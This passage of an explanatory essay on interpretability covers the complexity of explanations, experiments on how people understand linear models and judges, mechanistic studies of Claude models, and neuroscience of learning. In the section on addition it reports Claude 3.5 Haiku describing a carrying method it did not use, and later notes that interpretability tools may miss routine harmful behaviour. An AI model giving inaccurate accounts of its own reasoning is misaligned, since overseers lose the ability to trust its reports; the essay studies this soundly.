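With this change, explaining the whole model becomes easier than explaining one decision. For example, the rule with a threshold of 4 accepts five of the eight possible inputs. If all eight are equally likely and nothing is fixed, a random input gets the same decision as the accepted input (1, 0, 1) with probability 5/8. Fixing x₂ = 0 lowers this to 1/2, so fixing more variables can make the explanation of a single decision worse. Averaged over all eight inputs, however, fixing x₂ raises the probability of agreement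 from 17/32 to 18/32. If a fraction p of cases is accepted, two random cases get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². This function is convex, so dividing the cases into groups never lowers the average probability of agreement.

For the global version, a program can therefore start with all the inputs and remove them one at a time, as long as the average probability stays at or above δ. When it can remove no more, no smaller subset of the remaining inputs meets that threshold. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that computes its outputs quickly, including a neural network. The corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard for neural networks and ensembles of trees, even on a fixed dataset. Bassan and colleagues leave open whether simpler models, such as linear ones, allow still better results.

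With the restriction to a fixed dataset, a customer number included in the records would count as a complete explanation even if the model ignored it. Only one record matches each number, so fixing the number always leaves the decision the same. A milder version of this problem can arise whenever a few features together identify most people in the data. The looser definition also allows exponentially many minimal explanations of the same model, and the procedure returns only one of them.

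### Computation and human understanding

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as comparing a formal measure of interpretability with common beliefs about a subjective idea. They do not claim to have found the right definition, and they concede that the ranking depends on which questions one picks. The 2025 work on ensembles also distinguishes its computational sense of interpretability from human understanding.

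The results also concern the worst case, as Blum and Rivest's theorem about training does, so a question can be NP-complete for networks in general and still be easy to answer for the network a particular lender uses. Even an answer that is easy to compute may be too long for anyone to use. A program could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a linear model with a million inputs, but that reason might contain 400,000 inputs. Only experiments with readers can show which explanations people can use.

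These methods also need a complete decision rule, which the lender has for a score or a network but not for a loan officer. For an officer, a program cannot compute an exact answer even to the minimum-change question. The lender would have to present altered applications and see what the officer decides.

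## Experiments with people who try to understand a model or a person

A linear model with two features is simulatable in Lipton's sense. Designers often also hope that people who see the weights will know when to rely on the model and when to overrule it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They measured how well people understood and used a trained model, and did not ask about the learning algorithm.

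### Estimating apartment prices with a model's help

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. They saw eight features of each apartment, including floor area and distance from the subway, and a linear model's prediction of the price. The model used either two features or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers fixed the weights and chose the apartments so that the two models gave the same rounded prediction in almost every case. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model.

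The two-feature model's predictions follow a simple formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000. The two models explained 82% of the variance in prices.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each version of the model and another 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

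People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately, while people who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. These two groups' average errors differed by $129,000, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. The people who saw all eight weights could in principle have calculated the model's prediction exactly, but few seem to have done so, which suggests that even eight features may be too many for simulatability in practice.

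The first ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary, and the model priced them more accurately than the participants did, so everyone would have done better by copying it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. Having a model clearly helped, but which version people had made little difference, since average errors in estimating the price varied by at most $16,000 between versions.

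### Catching the model's large mistakes

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment at about $1.5 million, which was surely far too high. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this mistaken price than people who did not, although the researchers had expected the weights to help people notice the mistake. The group with two visible weights estimated $1.48 million on average.

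The eleventh apartment was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million. People without a model came closest to the true price, and people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who saw only the predictions.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices a tenth as high in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

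In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before seeing the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice, which is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference in how closely participants followed the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Another group saw the hidden model's predictions under the label "Human Expert" and followed them no more closely.

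This time, visible weights did not make people worse at correcting the large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. Participants had already looked closely at each apartment before the weights could distract them. They also saw their own first estimate as they gave the final one, whereas in the earlier experiments they saw their guess at the model's prediction. In those experiments, people who could see the two weights tended to guess the inflated price correctly, and may then have stuck to it. People who could not see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

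The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model's mistake. With the message, people corrected the mistake more whether or not they could see the weights, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

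The table shows the published test results converted into standard deviations. The first column compares the visible two-feature model with the other three versions, and the second compares it with the hidden eight-feature model. The third compares visible with hidden weights for the 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms.

| Experiment | Better at guessing predictions | Difference in following ordinary predictions | Closer to the large mistake |
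|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |
| 3 | not measured | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no message | not measured | not reported | 0.37 |
| 4, with message | not measured | not reported | 0.00 (not significant) |

The benefit for simulatability is large, while the harm is small to moderate and depends on the procedure. The cause of the harm is less certain. The harm persisted without the guessing step in the fourth experiment, so sticking to an earlier guess cannot fully explain it. The researchers favour the explanation that the weights overloaded people with information and drew their attention away from the apartment's odd features. But they did not measure attention, and the red message included instructions on what to do as well as where to look, so it might have worked whatever the cause.

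The finding that visible weights do not affect how closely people follow a model comes from a planned comparison of only two of the four versions. When the third experiment's results are averaged over both sizes of model, people followed the model's advice significantly more closely if they could see its weights. The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both models with visible weights and 0.55 for the two-feature model with hidden weights.

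### Working through different types of model

The hidden model in these experiments was still linear. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compared linear models with networks in an experiment with 1,000 people from Prolific, another recruitment website. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three units in a hidden layer. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning, so participants could not rely on background knowledge.

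For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition. They then had to say what the model would do if one input changed slightly, with their earlier calculations on the screen but no new blanks to fill in. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a check and said they had fully tried. The table gives the share of correct answers:

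| | Output for a given input | Output after a small change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and about 25% in the third.

On the first task, logistic regression was not significantly easier than the network. The correction for multiple comparisons was strict, so the test may have missed a small difference. Both worksheets used the same kind of arithmetic, which fits Lipton's view that a model's size matters more to simulatability than its type. Decision trees were much easier, probably because a reader follows a single path and only has to compare numbers.

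Participants did clearly better with logistic regression on the second task, where their answers about the network were no better than guesses. Changing one input to a weighted sum alters one term, but changing one input to a network can affect every hidden unit and switch some of them on or off. Refused loan applicants often ask about the effect of such a change.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. The count can vary between inputs to the same model. One of their trees takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. Participants' accuracy on trees fell as the count rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some people spent over half an hour on a network. No other type of model in the study was as large, so the results don't show whether participants failed because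 of the networks' size or because of the type of model.

The kind of complexity also matters. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of if-then rules for choosing food or medicine for imaginary aliens. Each extra line added about a second to people's answer time. Each extra intermediate concept, a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. People answered more slowly when the rules named these concepts than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time.

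None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. This may not hold for more complex sets, because the longest had only ten lines. The instructions also put accuracy before speed, and the analysis kept only 367 of 900 recruits, mostly because the others had failed practice questions. As in the network experiment, people answered questions about a changed input less accurately than questions that asked for the output.

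Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to put numbers on such effects. They collected 334 responses to an online quiz about random mathematical formulas, with questions on both simulatability and decomposability. They then fitted a linear model to a score that combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence:

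score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of these

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while putting a cosine around an expression lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the cosine directly encloses another function, such as a square root. A long weighted sum can therefore be easier to read than a short formula with nested functions.

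This suggests that the layers of nonlinear functions in a deep network make it harder to understand than its size alone would. The evidence is indirect, though, because the quiz used sines, cosines, powers and roots instead of the simpler functions common in networks. The fit also explains only about half of the variation in scores.

### Other tests of transparency

Showing people a model's internals doesn't always make their decisions worse. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people used a model to predict demand for bikes. Some saw plots of each feature's effect, while for others the model's workings were hidden. Those who saw the plots had slightly lower average errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

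More detail can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations in Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2024) studied systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Participants given the most detailed explanations found them complicated, and the explanations seemed to persuade some of them that wrong queries were right. Those given little detail were more cautious about accepting the system's answers.

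The apartment experiments show whether people correct a model's mistake, but not whether they know why the model made it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) comes closer to testing the latter. Participants work with a model of bike demand trained on only part of the data, and choose which of six ranges of a feature contains a large error. The right answer is the range where the model's predictions differ most from those of a model trained on all the data. Someone who knew which records were missing might be able to work out the answer in advance, so this test is closer to algorithmic transparency than questions about a model's output are.

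### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

Experimenters cannot show participants the weights a judge uses, so similar experiments on understanding people have to use other methods. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested whether people feel they understand a human decision maker better than an algorithm doing the same job, and whether that feeling persists after they try to explain how the decision maker works.

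Three experiments on Mechanical Turk had about 400 participants each. In the first, participants read about a parole decision that depended on the risk of reoffending. Some read that a judge on the parole board assessed this risk, and others read that the COMPAS software did. In the second experiment, a recruiter or an algorithm assessed video interviews, and in the third, a radiologist or an algorithm looked for osteoarthritis in MRI scans.

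Half the participants first rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and then explained it in detail. The other half explained it first and then rated their understanding. Participants were told to write "GAP" wherever they did not know a step. Both halves did the same amount of work, so people had no more reason to drop out of one than the other.

Psychologists had used this method to study the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. The average ratings were:

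| | Rated before explaining | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Parole algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Hiring algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Scan algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

The ratings were lower after explaining in every case, but the difference was much larger for people than for algorithms. The gap between the judge and the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The recruiter was still rated 0.80 points higher than the algorithm, so explaining did not always remove the sense of understanding people better than algorithms.

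Participants rated how well they felt they understood the decisions, and nobody checked their explanations against what judges or COMPAS do. Asking for a detailed explanation may also have changed what participants meant by understanding. Someone could reasonably claim to understand a judge after thinking of the obvious considerations, such as the criminal record, and then withdraw the claim when asked for every step. The results show that people overestimate how fully they could describe a human decision process, but not that their knowledge of judges is worthless or that they know equally little about judges and algorithms.

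### Do people project their own thinking onto others?

Bonezzi and colleagues think projection explains part of the illusion. People have some sense of how they would judge a defendant, and assume that a judge does much the same. They are less likely to assume this of an algorithm, because it seems less like them.

The researchers tested this idea by changing people's confidence in their own judgement. They told some of the 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess the risk of reoffending, and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Participants then rated how well they understood their own way of assessing the risk, and then the judge's or the algorithm's. Finally, they explained the judge's or the algorithm's process and rated their understanding of it again.

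After the explanation, ratings of the judge fell by 1.38 points among people who had read that the task was easy and by 0.48 among those who had read that it was difficult. Ratings of the algorithm fell by 0.72 and 0.91 points respectively, which was not a significant difference. People's ratings of their own understanding also correlated more strongly with their ratings of the judge (0.76) than with their ratings of the algorithm (0.48).

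Judges are human, so learning that ordinary people find a task easy is some evidence about how judges do it. Participants in this experiment may have relied on that inference instead of imagining that the judge had the same thoughts they did.

A further experiment avoids this problem. Before rating their understanding, some participants described what made them different from a radiologist or from an algorithm. Among these participants, explaining reduced the ratings by 0.36 points for the radiologist and 0.65 for the algorithm, compared with 1.06 and 0.51 among the others. Thinking about the differences had already lowered the first rating for the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25, so explaining had less false confidence to remove. This supports the projection account, although Bonezzi and colleagues say that other causes probably contribute.

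In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) points out that people may trust a judge for a different reason. Becoming a judge takes years of competition, so success suggests sound decisions even if nobody knows how the judge makes them. A good track record could reassure people about an algorithm in the same way. This may explain why people trust experts, but not why they say they understand them.

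### From laypeople to experts

Most participants in these studies were laypeople who did a short task for a few dollars, and none of the decisions affected them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that data scientists or experts in a field might behave differently, as might people working with other kinds of model. An auditor can spend days on a model and do the arithmetic with software. The shares of people who worked through a logistic regression or a small network by hand are therefore weak evidence of whether an auditor could check one.

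The researchers in the apartment study used the model's visible weights to predict one of its mistakes. They saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms, and invented one to test the participants. Laypeople were worse at catching the mistake when they could see the same weights. But training does not guarantee that people will use such information well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and co-workers, who found that data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them.

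Developers can also retrain a model, which none of the participants could do, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well developers understand a learning algorithm.

The studies of judges, recruiters and radiologists are similarly limited because participants knew almost nothing about the particular decision maker and relied mostly on their own idea of the task. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for ten years can draw on the judge's past rulings. The lawyer may still be unable to describe how the judge thinks, but could show some understanding by predicting the next ruling.

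## Examining the internals of trained networks and of brains

The apartment-price model had at most eight weights, each for a named feature, whereas a language model has billions of unlabeled weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what such a network computes by examining the activity inside it, then change that activity to test their explanation. They mostly study trained models, so their work bears more directly on decomposability than on algorithmic transparency. In small networks, however, it has also shown how a solution forms during training.

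### A small network that adds on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After thousands more passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply.

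The finished network treats numbers as positions on circles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers with standard identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is right. A single frequency k does not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer's scores add up to 5, while those of the answer that is 8 too high add up to about 1.4.

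Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and tested it by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting the five frequencies ruined the network's performance, while deleting the others did no harm. They also measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies throughout training, and found that the circular method had been growing for thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came as a penalty on large weights, similar to the one in ridge regression, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

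This is a good account of how one network learned, but it does not fully apply to another training run, because a different random seed leads to different frequencies. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and co-workers showed that modest changes to the architecture can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same task. An analyst who had read only the training code would not have known which algorithm to expect.

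### Why one neuron has several meanings

Unlike language, the numbers in modular addition have a simple structure that mathematicians already understood. Single neurons in a language model typically respond to several unrelated things, probably because of superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three internal features, A, B and C. It can assign the direction (1, 0) to A, (−0.5, 0.87) to B and (−0.5, −0.87) to C. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and ignores negative totals. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0). The total is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so the later layer detects only A.

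The first neuron takes part in all three directions, so it has no single meaning. If A and B occur together, however, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readout for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for internal features that rarely occur together, as is true of most concepts in ordinary text.

### Extracting internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activity x of a layer, computes a much longer list of internal features a, and rebuilds the activity from them:

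a = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Da

Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣaᵢ. Like the lasso penalty, the second term sets most of the aᵢ to zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example as "Texas".

A transcoder has a similar design, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes that computation at one point. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a version in which each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

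A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each token separately. The transcoder replaces only the perceptrons.

### Linking internal features in a graph

An attribution graph traces how internal features lead to the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues draw the graph with the attention patterns held at their values on that prompt. They also add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder and the original model. The input to each internal feature is then a weighted sum, like a credit score. For example, an earlier internal feature with activity 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.

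Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A pruning program typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. People then sort the remaining internal features into labelled groups by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these graphs to a range of tasks, including one where Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there, together with "capital", to "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was both reasoning in two steps and using a memorised association.

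The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" group from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, and proposes a way to automate the grouping and labelling.

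### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The same method showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with internal features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to one for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths produce 95.

The last-digit path depends on internal features that act like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs such an intermediate step. At this stage, a feature's input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, and the feature is active when that input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two sums have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four amounts appear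 in both totals. The input for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore exceed the threshold too, so no single step of this kind can detect only sums of 5.

The interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the last-digit group changed the ending of the answer but not its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same logic would give 92.

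The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995, and the entry helped the model predict it. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the label is right, because Lindsey and colleagues had derived it from arithmetic prompts and the effect in the citation matched it.

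When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. In the graph for that conversation, the researchers found the same parallel paths as before and no carrying. The description was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to find the last digit, but it left out the approximate path and added the carrying step.

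Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add because doing so lowered its loss. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. This is a single case of a false self-report, and testing how well language models report their reasons in general requires more than one sum. But the case shows what examining the internals can add, because the answer and the explanation were both plausible and neither gave any sign of the parallel paths.

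### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that does not require training a second network. They ask how a small change in the activity h at some layer would change the activity in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand texts gives one matrix for each layer:

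J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying the activity by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that, in an average context, this activity would make the model more likely to output that token at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required a similar unstated step, these swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

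These results could be misleading if the direction for "ant" already contained a little of the answer "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the unspoken step typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answer. The model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

The active lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, yet they have a large effect on reasoning. The researchers built representations of unspoken steps without using the lens and split each one into the part the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading back into the lens directions.

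Routine processing seems to bypass these directions. In one experiment, researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model output "French", and when asked for an author who wrote in it, "Victor Hugo". But when asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish, so the information needed to write Spanish was evidently stored somewhere the replacement did not affect.

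Several limitations restrict what an auditor could learn from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behavior might become so routine that the lens would not detect it. The lens lists single tokens without showing how they relate to one another, and its output is mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. Exchanges worked poorly for number words, possibly because the model represents small numbers differently.

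All of these experiments used Anthropic's own models, but people outside the company have checked some of the results. Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A tutorial on the Hugging Face website, *J-Space*, also reproduces a small example.

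### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One cause is incomplete reconstruction. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%. In a smaller model with 18 layers, substituting the transcoder's output for the real one changed the most likely next token on half of a set of test prompts. Error terms in the graph account for the difference, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

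The graph has another gap because it treats attention patterns as fixed. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but it omits the interesting part, which is how the model found the right place to copy from.

A replacement model can also give the right output by a different route than the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer. They therefore put most weight on how an intervention changes the original model's answer.

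More than one circuit may explain the same behaviour. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Either unit alone reproduces every output, so a researcher who stops at the first sufficient circuit will describe only half the mechanism. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

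An explanation of a network may not need to be unique to satisfy an engineer, as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Such an explanation is less satisfactory for a refused loan applicant, because another could predict the same refusals but give different reasons for them. Interventions can rule out some of the competing explanations, but probably not all of them in a large network.

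In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear classifier trained directly on the network's activity did better, including on kinds of request absent from its training data, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Defenders reply that this test favoured the simpler method because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Internal features may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues defend attribution graphs in a similar way, arguing that simpler tools can often test a mechanism once someone has guessed it, but that guessing it is the hard part. The parallel paths for addition partly support this, although other researchers had already described something similar. Lindsey and colleagues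 also concede that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

### The learning rules of brains

Developers specify a network's learning rule before training starts, whereas neuroscientists have to infer the brain's learning rule from experiments. Their best-supported account is of how the brain learns from reward.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal instead, and their activity dipped if the juice failed to come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this resembles the prediction error in a known learning algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm updates an expectation V after each reward r:

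V ← V + α(r − V)

If the reward is 1 and α is 0.1, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, and reaches about 0.88 after 20 trials. The error r − V is large at first but nearly disappears by then. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −0.88, which corresponds to the dip. The full algorithm also compares each expectation with the next one, which explains why the response moves to the signal.

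Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it. Animals normally learn little about a new signal if an older one already predicts the reward. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats just as such a predicted reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the new signal. The exact learning rule is still disputed. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits an algorithm that works backward from a reward to its possible causes.

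Even a settled theory of dopamine would not explain how each connection in the cortex changes. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, for example, the slope of the loss on the three-record data is b(14ab − 23) for a and a(14ab − 23) for b. The factor in brackets is the same for both weights, so a signal like dopamine could broadcast it. But the right change to a also depends on b, which is the weight of a different connection.

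To learn, a network must work out how much each connection contributed to an error, which neuroscientists call the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it by backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Synapses in the brain mostly transmit in one direction, and nobody has found a mechanism by which each synapse could receive information about the strength of later connections.

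Learning may not require an exact copy of those strengths. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that simple networks can learn when errors travel back through fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually align with them. In later tests, such schemes did much worse than backpropagation on difficult image tasks. In a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni and colleagues reported evidence of more specific signals in the brain. Mice controlled a display through a few chosen neurons, some of which had to become more active and others less. The signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, differed between the two groups of neurons in a way that could guide learning.

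Lillicrap and Kording hoped to understand brains through a short description of their architecture, objective and learning rule. The cortex's learning rule is still unknown. Even if someone found it, predicting a loan officer's judgement would require knowing the initial state of the officer's brain and the officer's years of experience, which nobody recorded.

### What wiring maps add

A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. Researchers make one by cutting preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

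Such a map can predict what neurons do. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple computer model of the fly's brain, then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. The model predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions.

A map of the connections between neurons does not record every property that affects a neuron's response. To estimate the missing properties in the fly's visual system, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the connections in an artificial network to match the map, then used gradient descent to train the network to detect motion. The trained network's activity agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. This does not show that flies learn to see by gradient descent, because the researchers used it only to estimate the unknown properties.

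In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before preparing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together they were.

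One would expect this pattern if neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. It does not prove that learning produced the pattern, because the map records a single moment and inherited development could lead to the same result. Making the map also requires killing the animal, so researchers cannot then change a connection in that brain to test what it does. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but they still cannot fully predict its behaviour.

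### A microprocessor as a test of the methods

Nobody has a complete account of a brain, so neuroscientists cannot check their methods against one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried those methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 from early home computers and games consoles. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as the chip's behaviour.

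"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first reports the effects of disabling one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor running three video games, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain area. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. Each of these carries out some small general operation that one game needs and another does not, although the usual logic of such studies might lead a researcher to label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

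Other methods were similarly misleading. Some transistors switched most often when the most recently displayed pixel had a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond most to certain images, but these transistors had no special role in producing brightness. A statistical analysis of all the transistors together did identify the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations. None of the methods showed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.

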